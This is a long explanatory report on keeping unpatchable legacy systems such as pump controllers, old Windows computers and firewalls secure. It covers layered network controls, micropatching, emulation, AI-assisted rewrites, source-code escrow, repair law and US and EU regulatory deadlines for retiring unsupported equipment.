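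Even a near-perfect detection engine leaves a clear path for attackers who can bypass it, CyberRatings' chief executive, Vikram Phatak, said, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*. Some makers responded quickly. *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* reports that Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks products received a "Recommended" rating after a second round of tests, which three other companies' products already had.

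Firewalls' scores vary widely, which is a strong reason to check independent tests before buying one. The scores are less informative about protecting old controllers, because the testers used traffic typical of large companies. A high score also doesn't show how a firewall would handle a flaw that an attacker has just found and nobody has written a rule for.

### Controlled remote access

Contractors often maintain industrial equipment remotely. To do this safely, the contractor connects to a gateway in a separate buffer network, which requires a password and a second proof of identity. The gateway then opens a session on a jump host, a tightly secured computer that has the engineering software. The contractor sees the jump host's screen and operates it from a laptop. The laptop never exchanges traffic directly with the controller, so malware on the laptop can't send an exploit straight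 to the controller.

The NCSC recommends switching on contractors' remote connections only when someone needs them. If a contractor works on the system for four hours a month, this removes more than 99% of the time during which a stolen password would be useful. It also lets a utility cut off one contractor after a break-in at that company without affecting the others.

A badly protected jump host can give an attacker an easy way in. The attackers also targeted a larger Polish heating plant, where they logged in to the remote-access portal with accounts that needed no second proof of identity. CERT Polska found that some of the portal's bookmarks for jump hosts contained saved passwords, so the attackers did not have to enter another one. At the US organisation they examined, CISA and USCG also found several computers serving as jump hosts without the extra security settings and monitoring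 they should have had. Neither investigation measured how often a well-protected jump host stops an intruder.

### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

A monitoring system learns or receives a description of a network's normal traffic and alerts staff to anything different, such as a new computer contacting a controller. It can work from a copy of the traffic, so the owner doesn't have to change the controller. But it doesn't block anything, and the NCSC warns against using it as a substitute for switching off unused commands and services.

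False alarms are a practical problem. If the control-room computer requests the tank level once a second, it sends 86,400 requests a day. A monitoring system that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce about 86 false alarms a day from that one controller, and staff would soon ignore them. Alerts for rare, important events cause fewer problems. Forescout recommends watching for changes to a controller's settings, operating mode or program.

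Some products that claim to detect unusual behaviour may mostly recognise known attacks. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for machine-learning systems, but had often trained and tested them on the same types of attack. Kus and colleagues tested several of these systems on a type of attack left out of the training data. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. Systems trained only on normal traffic can't memorise attacks, but they generally detect fewer of them and raise more false alarms. A buyer should therefore ask how a product performs on attacks it was not trained on.

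Even simple monitoring might have helped the smaller Polish heating plant. The attackers scanned its internal network on Sunday 21 December, eight days before they stopped the turbine. The scans came through a controller meant to communicate with the grid company, so its connections to many other devices should have looked suspicious. When the turbine stopped, the plant at first blamed engineers doing maintenance.

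Monitoring did help at the larger plant. Security software on its computers detected and blocked a data-destroying program, although there had been signs of intruders for several months. Old controllers generally can't run such software.

### Physical interlocks and manual operation

Owners can also limit the harm from an attacker who has already taken over a controller with a physical interlock, which prevents a dangerous condition whatever the controller does. For example, a float switch wired into a pump's power supply can turn the pump off when the tank is full. A simple float switch has no software, so an attacker can't exploit it over a network.

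An interlock protects only against the dangers its designers considered. A float switch that keeps a tank from overflowing does nothing if an attacker leaves the pump off until the tank is empty. Staff also have to test the switch, because its float can stick. If the safety device is itself a networked computer, like the one intruders reached at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, it needs the same protection as any other controller.

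Some controllers have a key switch with a "run" position that blocks changes to the program, settings and firmware. The FBI and EPA advise leaving the switch in this position except during updates. Staff should check the program before locking it, in case an attacker has already altered it.

According to the FBI and EPA, the disruption at US water utilities in July depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand. At the smaller Polish heating plant, operators began recovering about half an hour after the attack began to affect the plant, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs. CERT Polska credits their quick response with keeping the outage short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. However, the resets erased logs that investigators could have used.

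Running one station by hand is much easier than running all of them. Contractors often set up many sites the same way, so an attacker who succeeds at one may be able to repeat the attack at the others. If a utility has 60 stations that each need a visit every 12 hours, and a visit takes an hour including travel, it needs five crews working at all times, which few small utilities could sustain for long.

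### One pump controller behind each layer

Suppose an intruder has taken over an office computer at the utility that owns the fictional Hill Road pump station. The office computers, the control-room computer and the pump controller all start on one network. The table adds one control at a time, except in the last row, which replaces the jump host with a one-way link.

| Control added | What the intruder can still reach or do |
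|---|---|
| None | Contact the controller directly, stop the pumps, change its password or exploit any flaw in it |
| Contractor's modem removed | The same as before; only outsiders lose a way in |
| List of permitted connections | Contact the control-room computer and, after taking it over, send the controller anything |
| Gateway in front of the controller | Take over the control-room computer, but then only read the tank level and start or stop the pumps |
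| Virtual patches between the office and the control room | The same, but only with a stolen password or an exploit that no rule covers |
| Jump host as the only way into the control room | Contact the jump host, and go further only by hijacking someone's session or exploiting a flaw in it |
| Monitoring | The same, with a greater chance that staff will notice |
| Float switch and manual controls | The same, but without being able to overflow the tower or stop staff from running the pumps by hand |
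| One-way link in place of the jump host | Nothing in the control network, except through a USB stick, a contractor's laptop or a forgotten connection |

Removing the modem would have prevented an attack like those in July, but it does not stop this intruder. A utility with little money should still start by removing it, setting strong passwords and practising manual operation, because these steps are cheap and address attacks that have already happened. The list of permitted connections should come next. The gateway takes more effort, but it becomes more valuable as AI makes it easier to find unknown flaws in the controller.

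The table also holds only if each control fails separately. But a utility may buy one firewall that enforces the list, applies the virtual patches and handles remote access. An attacker with administrator rights on that firewall could disable all three at once, as the attackers in Poland could with the FortiGates. Putting the command gateway on a separate device, with a different password and preferably from a different maker, would leave at least one barrier between that attacker and the pumps.

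## Can someone other than the vendor repair or rebuild it?

Some equipment is unpatchable only because nobody pays for a fix or has permission to write one. Nobody has measured how much equipment this includes, but the share is probably large among old Windows computers and Linux-based routers, because outsiders already patch both. It is probably smaller among industrial controllers, because fewer people understand their firmware. No outsider can change code in read-only memory.

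An outsider can alter a few instructions in the old program, move the program to newer hardware, or rewrite it in another language.

### How micropatching works

A micropatch is a small change made directly to a compiled program. *VERIBIN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a function stores a value in one of 1,024 numbered slots. The function rejects slot numbers that are too high but doesn't check for negative ones, so an attacker who asks for slot −5 can overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

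The engineer first has to find this function among the machine instructions. A decompiler makes those instructions easier to read. If the flaw is in a well-known library, software can also search for code that resembles the library's published code.

The repair is one extra check that rejects negative numbers. The engineer tries to change as few bytes as possible, because the rest of the program refers to code and data by their positions. If the check doesn't fit, the engineer can replace an existing instruction with a jump to unused space, put the check there, and jump back.

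The next step is to show that nothing else has changed. Wu and colleagues' tool, VeriBin, traces the possible paths through the old and new versions of the function. It classes a patch as safe if the new version accepts no input that the old one rejected, and handles every input it still accepts exactly as before. On 86 pairs of programs, it was right 93% of the time and took about 22 minutes on average. All its mistakes were safe patches that it classed as unsafe. But a patch can meet both conditions without removing the flaw, so the engineer also has to try the exploit against it.

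Finally, someone has to install the patch, either by loading altered firmware onto the device or by changing a running program in the computer's memory. Some devices reject firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) gives the Amazon Echo and Apple HomePod as examples, but says that many cheap devices have no such protection. That makes it easier to repair them, and also easier for an attacker to load malicious firmware.

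### DARPA's programme and later tools

Engineers used to do most of this by hand, with little assurance that the system would still work afterwards, according to DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency. Its Assured Micropatching programme paid companies and universities to build tools for each step. The goal, according to DARPA's *AMP*, was to cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the tools achieved this, but gives no measurements.

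The public demonstrations have been modest. Lobato's *Systems engineering approach to engine test stand development for micropatching evaluations* describes a trial on the controller of a 6.7-litre Cummins diesel engine, done without the controller's source code. A micropatch corrected a deliberate error in one of the controller's calculations, and the engine was then run on a test stand to check the result. At a November 2023 event, one student team produced 16 patches in two days, according to Assured Information Security's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software*. The patches were different attempts to fix a single bug that made rovers misread temperature messages. Outsiders can evidently change the firmware of a real controller, but neither exercise shows how often they could fix a security flaw in one.

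*SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures, though for ordinary computer programs. Its tool decompiles only the function that needs fixing, lets someone edit it as source code, and compiles it back into the original program. This is difficult because decompiled code can look right but behave wrongly. For example, a decompiler may show one record as several variables, and the compiler may then store them in a different order from the one the rest of the program relies on. SCRIBE avoids this by copying the layout from the original program.

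The team used SCRIBE to fix 13 of 14 known flaws in two widely used sets of command-line tools. In a separate test, 18 people of varying experience succeeded every time with SCRIBE and 3.7% of the time without it. Three AI models from 2025 succeeded 100% of the time with it and 0% without it. With the right tools, people and models can install a fix in a compiled program without being experts in machine code, but they still need to know what the fix should be.

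For open-source components, someone has often already written the fix. Jänich and colleagues take the corrected version of a library, find the parts that differ from the old version in the device, and transplant only those. Their prototype fixed 76% of the flaws it targeted in a standard benchmark and 96% in a set of 30 real firmware images. It works on Linux devices with a common type of 32-bit processor, including many routers and cameras. For a controller that runs its maker's own operating system, there is no corrected public version to copy from.

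### A commercial service for old Windows computers

The best-known commercial service is 0patch, which has written micropatches for unsupported versions of Windows since 2020. Its software changes programs in memory as they run, so staff don't have to restart the computer and can switch off a single patch if it causes trouble. In *Welcome to your new family, Windows 10!*, Kolšek (2025) promises at least five years of patches for Windows 10, at €25 or €35 per computer per year. At the higher price, a utility with 40 computers would pay €4,200 for three years, compared with $17,080 for Microsoft's updates.

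These patches can be very small. In May 2026, 0patch fixed a flaw that let an attacker on the local network crash a Windows server that handles logins by sending it one message with an overlong user name. The program applied a limit measured in bytes to characters that take two bytes each, so it allowed names up to twice as long as the space reserved for them. Microsoft fixed this by rewriting several parts of the function. According to 0patch's *Micropatches released for Windows Netlogon Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2026-41089)* (2026), its patch is a single instruction that halves the limit for the one value an attacker controls.

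0patch is cheaper but fixes fewer flaws. Kolšek says it leaves out many that only Microsoft and the original finders understand, because attackers almost never exploit them. That made sense when working out a flaw from its patch took a skilled person days. But Microsoft had found the login flaw internally, and before the end of the month another company, Aretiq AI, had used the official patch to work out how to trigger it. As AI makes this easier, more of the flaws that 0patch skips will become worth exploiting.

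Third-party patches also have technical limits. 0patch cannot directly patch the Windows kernel, because Windows detects the change and restarts, but it can sometimes block an attack earlier, in a part of Windows that it can change. It doesn't patch programs written in Java or .NET. 0patch's *How can you create a micropatch so much faster* concedes that memory errors are easier to fix than mistakes in a program's logic. A small patch is unlikely to help with a flaw like Rockwell's poorly protected Logix key, because the controller and the engineering software would both have to change.

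Volunteers have kept other equipment updated. OpenWrt, an open-source project that began after Linksys released the code for a popular router in 2003, replaces a router's entire firmware and supplies updates long after many makers have stopped. It has dropped some models with very little memory because newer versions of Linux no longer fit on them.

### Old software on new hardware

A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, so an old copy of Windows XP can run inside it on a new, supported computer. An emulator also imitates a different kind of processor. For example, companies sell emulators for the VAX, a computer line that dates from 1977 and still has software in industrial use.

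An engineer can move a laboratory instrument's control program this way by copying the old computer's disk into a file, starting it in a virtual machine and connecting the instrument to the new computer. Staff can then save a copy of the whole system and restore it within minutes of an attack. They no longer depend on second-hand parts, and the new computer can restrict what the old system sends and receives.

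An old system keeps all its flaws when it runs in a virtual machine, so an attacker who can reach Windows XP there can exploit it just as before. Emulation removes a flaw only if it was in the part the emulator replaces. For example, Ruffle, an open-source replacement for Flash Player, runs old Flash files without any of Adobe's code. Its developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

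The move can also fail for practical reasons. The instrument may need an interface card that doesn't fit a new computer, or a licence tied to the old one. Programs that measure time by counting processor steps may run too fast. A pump controller is wired to sensors and motors, so it is harder to move to a virtual machine than the control-room computer.

### A Visual Basic system rewritten by a coding agent

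Rewriting a system can eliminate old flaws, but it has usually cost too much. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tested whether AI changes that, using a business system for shopping malls that has been in use for over two decades and has more than 200 clients. The system is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008.

The researchers chose 12 features, from a simple list of colours to a purchasing workflow of almost 12,000 lines. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the old source code, a template for the new system and one standard prompt. The agent rewrote each feature in C#, a modern language, with no human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, had catalogued 331 business rules and database operations in it, and checked which worked the same way in the new version.

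| Features | Behaviour preserved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple | 92% | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
| Four medium | 81% | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| Two complex | 47% | 7 min 38 s | about $10 |
| All 12 | 70% | 4 min 54 s | $4.19 |

Of the agent's 100 failures, 94 were things it left out, such as imports, reports, notifications and checks, even though it had the old code. It did best where the old programmers had kept the rules together and worst where they had scattered them through the code for screens and buttons. In the purchasing workflow, the old system emailed managers about a large request and held it until they approved it. The new version didn't send the email and created the request without waiting for approval.

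An omission like that is hard to spot because the program runs normally. If an agent rewrote a pump program and left out the delay that keeps a hot motor from restarting, staff might not notice until the motor burned out.

Rewriting all 12 features cost $50.29, or about $1.40 per thousand lines of old code. At that rate, a first draft of the system's core and both modules in the study, about 1.3 million lines, would cost roughly $1,900. Checking the code would cost far more, about 180 times as much as rewriting it if an engineer paid $15,000 a month spent one day on each feature.

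The study probably understates what AI can now do. It used Opus 4.6, an older model, and allowed only one attempt. Alves and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounds of human feedback improved the results considerably. But the agent had the complete source code and an expert to check its work, and the owner of an abandoned product may have neither. Companies already use AI for easier migrations on a large scale. Amazon has used it to move about 30,000 applications to a newer version of Java, according to *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026), which also warns that AI-written code can contain new vulnerabilities.

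### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

AI can also write the repair for a single flaw. Sistany reports that recent research systems produce "plausible" patches for more than 80% of the flaws in C and C++ benchmarks. A plausible patch stops the original exploit and passes the program's existing tests. According to Sistany, makers of commercial tools advertise that developers accept 60% to 70% of the tools' patches.

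A patch can meet that standard and still be too narrow, like a firewall rule based on one exploit. If the controller crashes on any file name over 64 characters, a patch that rejects names over 150 would stop a 200-character exploit and pass every test, but a 100-character name would still crash the controller. A patch that disabled file loading would also pass if nobody had written a test for loading files. The benchmarks consist of flaws that somebody has already located and can reproduce, in programs with good tests, whereas old firmware often has no tests.

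Vendors also release incomplete patches. In 2018, 0patch published a micropatch for a flaw in a Microsoft database component the day after the flaw became public. Microsoft's patch came 18 days later and was incomplete, according to 0patch's *Are your patches as good as original vendor patches*. Microsoft's next patch worked the same way as the micropatch.

Sistany argues that once a correct patch exists, the costly work is finding out what else the change affects, adapting it to older versions, scheduling the release and getting customers to install it. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of these costs, so the argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It is consistent with the Verizon data, in which most of the neglected flaws already had patches.

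A utility that needs 30 working days to visit 60 pump stations would pay $12,000 in labour, at $400 a day, to install a patch that a model might write for a few hundred dollars. The next flaw would require another round of visits, so it makes sense to save up minor fixes and install them together.

Repairing certified equipment takes further work, because evaluators may have to approve the changed software. Michael Crystal of the research company Draper says in the company's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* that this work is largely manual and involves combing through piles of documents. Draper's micropatching tool, built for the DARPA programme, therefore produces a mathematical proof that the patch made only the intended change. This could save a great deal of testing, but only if the evaluators accept the proof in place of the tests.

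### Escrow and the release of code

Outsiders can repair or rebuild a system much more easily if they have the original source code. Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits the code with a third party, which gives it to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy or failure to provide agreed support. The specified events often don't include the end of support for a product, so a buyer who wants the code at that point has to negotiate for that term.

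The deposit should also include the tools and instructions needed to build the program, and somebody should test the deposit by building a working copy, since a maker can easily forget to deposit the latest version. If the device accepts only signed firmware, the customer needs either the signing key or a final update that lets owners install their own firmware. The final update is safer, because anyone who stole a shared key could sign malicious firmware for every device of that model.

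A maker can instead publish the code. In January 2025 Google released most of the software for the Pebble smartwatch, whose maker had closed in 2016. It had to leave out other companies' code, including the Bluetooth software, so volunteers could not build a working version until they had replaced the missing parts. Makers of industrial equipment would face the same difficulty because they also use other companies' components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages but does not require makers to release their code when support ends, either publicly or to a company that will take over the repairs.

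Publishing code that nobody will maintain could do more harm than good. Source code is the easiest form of software for AI models to search for vulnerabilities, and attackers would have it too. It is better to give the code to a maintainer with secure funding. If 3,000 utilities shared a discontinued controller and each paid $120 a year, they could employ two engineers at $15,000 a month each. Getting all 3,000 to pay is hard, because each would benefit from the patches even if only the others paid.

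### Repair rights and liability

An outsider repairing a system without the maker's help may need to decompile its program or break a digital lock. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to break such locks, even on equipment they own, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The 2024 exemptions cover repairs to consumer devices, vehicles and medical equipment. Repair advocates had also asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment in general, but the Librarian granted one only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. A utility that needs to break the lock on a pump controller to repair it has no equivalent exemption.

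EU law is more permissive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, although a contract may set conditions.

If an outsider's patch floods a treatment plant, who pays will probably depend largely on the contract. Owners who use such a patch give up less recourse than they might expect, because vendors also disclaim responsibility for their patches. Microsoft, for example, licenses one of its hotfixes "as-is", with the user bearing the risk. But an outsider's patch may void a warranty or breach a maintenance contract, which matters more for a hospital scanner under contract than for a controller whose maker has stopped supporting it.

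Injured members of the public are in a different position because they signed no contract. The EU's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others can be liable as if they had made it. A one-instruction security fix probably isn't a substantial modification, but courts have yet to decide. Until they do, it makes sense for a small repair firm to insure itself and for an owner to ask to see the policy.

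### What vendors say against outside patches

In *If somebody tries to hot-patch an already-hot-patched function*, Raymond Chen of Microsoft (2026) objects that outside patches can interfere with official ones. Windows can update some programs while they run, using space that Microsoft reserves for such updates. If another company's software has already used that space to change a function that the update also changes, Windows has to restart instead. In the worst case, the other software makes its change midway through an update and leaves the program half-patched, with unpredictable results.

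This is a good reason to test outside patches carefully before putting them on a supported computer. That reason matters much less for a product that will get no more official updates, apart from a rare emergency patch like Microsoft's for Windows XP in 2017.

Others worry about quality and trust. In 2006, Jesper Johansson, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubted that unverified outside patches would be any better than Microsoft's. But he allowed that a business facing a high risk of a costly attack might consider one, according to eWeek's *Inside the Third-Party Patching Conundrum*. On these concerns, 0patch's *Can't attackers create malicious micropatches and deploy them to my computers* says that its staff write every patch themselves and keep each one small enough to review easily.

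The software that installs the patches is also a risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because a kernel component failed when it read the update. 0patch also has a kernel component and admits that it could crash a computer. But 0patch says this component never processes the patches, which makes a repeat of the CrowdStrike failure less likely. An owner can reduce the risk further by trying each patch on one spare computer first.

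Vendors are right that they know things outsiders don't. The Microsoft update that finally fixed the database flaw in 2018 also fixed several similar flaws that nobody had made public. 0patch itself advises customers to install official patches whenever they exist and cause no serious problems.

Oracle's *Software patching is critical to stay secure* adds that companies need regular patching to comply with regulations as well as to stay secure, and treats the vendor's patches as the way to do it. Kolšek answers, in a review reposted as *0patch Reviews*, that 0patch knows of no standard that explicitly mentions outside patches, so each auditor decides whether they count. An owner who needs to pass an audit should therefore ask the auditor before paying for outside patches.

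## Who can force retirement, and on what terms?

An outsider can repair a system only if its owner wants the repair. An owner who doesn't want to act can usually keep an unpatchable system for as long as it runs, because few authorities can order its removal. In the United States, CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to a hospital, a water utility or a private company. The EU's newest law imposes duties on manufacturers, not owners. The rules also differ in what triggers a deadline, what exceptions they allow and who pays.

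### The emergency order on Cisco firewalls

On 25 September 2025 CISA gave federal agencies five days to permanently disconnect some of their firewalls. Attackers were using previously unknown flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA) to run their own code without logging in. They also altered the start-up code, which sits in nominally read-only memory, so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Installing Cisco's patch therefore might not remove them.

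CISA's *ED 25-03* required agencies to find every ASA firewall and, by the next day, send CISA a copy of the memory of each public-facing one. If the copy showed a break-in, the agency had to disconnect the firewall immediately. Otherwise, agencies had to remove models whose support ended by 30 September 2025, but could keep models with support until August 2026 if they installed each new update within 48 hours.

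An agency with a critical need for an old firewall could also keep it, but had to install the latest update, explain the need to CISA and submit a plan for eventual removal. The order set no deadline for removal. In October 2025 CISA issued a similar emergency order on equipment from F5, another network company. It covered any F5 device past end of support, according to FedRAMP (2025), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

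By law, CISA can issue an emergency order only in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat. This power suits a firewall under attack, but the order may come after the attackers have got in.

### Directive 26-02 on unsupported edge devices

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, applies whether or not anyone is attacking. Its clock runs from the day of issue, and a device falls under it once support ends. It covers routers, firewalls, switches, wireless access points and other equipment that directs network traffic, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out the steps:

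| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move unsupported software to a supported version if one exists, unless this would hinder a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by that date, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
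| 5 August 2027 | Remove every unsupported edge device they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process that finds devices nearing end of support and removes them before that date |

The last step probably matters most in the long run, because it turns a single clean-up into routine replacement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already required agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible", according to Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, and the directive added dates to that requirement.

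It provides no extra money, so agencies have to pay for the new equipment. It also exempts operational technology, as well as cloud services that agencies buy through FedRAMP. If a federal agency owned the Hill Road pump station, it would have to replace an unsupported firewall there but could keep the unpatchable controller behind it.

CISA, FBI and NCSC urge other organisations to follow the directive voluntarily. But CISA's device list is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Publishing it would save a small utility hours of searching manufacturers' websites, and attackers would probably learn little from it, since they can search the same websites.

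### Do agencies comply with CISA's directives?

No public figures appear to exist yet on how many agencies have met the first deadlines of directive 26-02. The best available evidence concerns an earlier directive, 25-01, which required agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings, and 78 still had not by February 2026, as Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*.

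An agency that missed a single setting counted as a failure, so these figures don't measure how far behind the agencies were. Still, changing a setting usually costs much less than buying a firewall, and three-quarters of the agencies were at least eight months late. It would be surprising if most of them removed all their old edge devices on time.

The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply. Federal law requires agencies to follow CISA's directives, but CISA does not fine those that don't. It tracks the deadlines with OMB, and staffing cuts have left it with fewer people to do so. In October 2026 it was rebuilding after those cuts, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

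### Directive 26-04 and the flaws that can wait

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its older patching deadlines with directive 26-04, which ranks flaws by risk. CISA (2026) gives AI as one reason, since it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. For each flaw, an agency has to answer four questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the device?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
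- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the device, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three, so the agency has to work out only the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes how the answers determine the deadline:

| Time allowed | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for signs of a break-in | Flaws in the KEV catalogue that give total control |
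| Three days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as a flaw on an exposed device that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and some serious ones outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as a flaw on an unexposed device that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
| Until the next major upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

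Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. When CISA tried the system at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws it counted fell into the three-day group, and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

The system assumes that a patch exists. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, criticises CISA's guidance for not addressing flaws that have no patch. An agency with severe difficulty installing a patch has to contact CISA about an exception. The agency can also take the device off the internet, which often means a later deadline. This gives agencies a good reason to disconnect unpatchable devices.

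Disconnecting a device does not extend the deadline for a KEV flaw that gives total control. If no patch exists, the agency may have only three days to remove the device or get an exception. When CISA added a flaw in D-Link's unsupported storage devices to the KEV catalogue in April 2024, it required agencies to retire and replace them. But CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only after attackers have exploited it somewhere.

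Sistany argues that, for low-risk flaws, the directive has turned deferral from a failure into policy. Agencies used to fall behind on these flaws because they lacked staff. Now a binding order lets them wait until a system's next major upgrade, with no fixed date. An old system may never get another major upgrade, so the deadline may never arrive. Sistany still thinks CISA was right, because agencies would ignore an order to patch everything quickly.

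Sistany objects to the criteria. Three of the four partly estimate how likely someone else is to find and use the flaw, and CISA's approach dates from a time when that was rarer. A deep design flaw in an unexposed system gets the lowest priority, even though an AI model may now find it cheaply. Attackers can also read the directive and work out where agencies are likely to have left flaws unfixed. Setting a fixed review date for each deferred flaw would reduce this problem with little effort.

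### Why the clock in directive 26-04 is hard to evade

The time limit starts when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency's own systems record it, whichever comes first. Sistany considers the second trigger the directive's most important detail, because it applies before any attack. No other rule Sistany examined sets a deadline for a flaw just because an organisation knows about it.

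Such a duty would normally discourage people from looking for flaws, because if a maker had to fix every flaw within 60 days of finding it, the easiest way to comply would be to search less. CISA avoided this through an earlier directive that required automatic reporting. Scanning tools on agencies' networks send their findings to a central dashboard, and agencies that can't connect to it have to file reports by hand every two weeks. An agency that stopped scanning would leave a visible gap in the data.

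The dashboard can reveal a gap only for devices that someone expects to see on it. GAO's audit of connected devices found that most agencies lacked a complete and current inventory, so some old equipment may produce no findings and never start the clock. The method is also hard to extend to manufacturers because no authority automatically receives a company's internal list of flaws. Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification scheme or a term in a purchase contract could provide an independent record.

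Cloud suppliers face a stronger penalty than any CISA can impose on an agency. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to give them until January 2028 to adopt its new rules on flaws. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the start to 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 for suppliers that have a plan to comply. After the grace period, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules, and the supplier would lose its federal customers.

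### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell products containing software in the EU. Since September 2026, makers of both old and new products have had to warn of exploited flaws within 24 hours. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The notices go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which describes the process in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Makers must also inform affected users, who can then disconnect the product.

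A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. If the maker never produces a fix or a workaround, the report may never be due.

From 11 December 2027, makers must fix flaws throughout a "support period" that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. This period must last at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. Makers must state the end date, at least to the month, when they sell the product. They must also keep each security update available for at least ten years. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of the maker's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

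These rules will not help the owner of an old pump controller. Products that reached the market before December 2027 come under the support duty only if someone substantially modifies them after that. Even for new products, the Act does not make owners stop using them when support ends. The Act should keep future equipment patchable for longer. Makers will pay for this at first, though buyers will probably pay for some of it through higher prices.

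### US rules for medical devices

US medical-device law has a similar gap. Since March 2023, a company seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a device that can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for dealing with flaws after sale, provide patches, and supply a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these, which gives makers a strong incentive to comply because they can't sell the device without approval.

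The law sets no minimum number of years for patches. It also exempts devices whose makers applied before that date, unless they later seek approval for a change. Because hospitals keep scanners and infusion pumps for a decade or more, exempt devices will be in use well into the 2030s. Under FDA guidance since 2016, makers generally don't need new approval for a change that only improves security, although owners sometimes blame the agency for the lack of patches.

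The FDA has usually advised hospitals about insecure devices rather than ordering their removal. In 2015 it strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, because an attacker on the hospital's network could have changed the dose. Hospira had already stopped making the pump. The health department's security goals for hospitals, which include an inventory and timely patching, are also voluntary, according to ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026).

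| Rule | Who is bound | What starts the clock | Exceptions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order on Cisco firewalls | US civilian agencies | An attack in progress | Critical need, with a removal plan | Agencies |
| Directive 26-02 | US civilian agencies | Date of issue, then end of support | Operational technology, FedRAMP services | Agencies |
| Directive 26-04 | US civilian agencies, and suppliers through contracts | KEV listing or the agency's own finding | Case by case, through CISA | Agencies and suppliers |
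| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers selling in the EU | Maker learns of exploitation | Flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting | Makers |
| Cyber Resilience Act, support | Makers selling in the EU | Sale from December 2027 | Older products that nobody substantially modifies | Makers, then buyers |
| US medical-device law | Makers seeking approval | Application from March 2023 | Earlier devices without a new application | Makers, then hospitals |

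None of these rules requires a town to replace an old pump controller. In an earlier attempt to regulate security at US water utilities, the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections. Three states sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October.

### Should hospitals and utilities face deadlines?

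The best argument for forcing owners to retire old equipment is that attacks using it can harm other people. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hundreds of hijacked small-office and home routers, which Chinese state hackers had used to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that the manufacturers no longer supported. Their owners had little reason to replace them, because the routers still worked and the damage was done elsewhere.

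A deadline can also do harm. Suppose a rural hospital has one CT scanner, whose control computer runs an unsupported version of Windows. If the hospital has to remove the scanner before it can afford another, a stroke patient may have to travel an hour for the scan that doctors require before giving clot-dissolving drugs. An attack could also disable the scanner, but it might never happen, whereas the deadline will certainly arrive.

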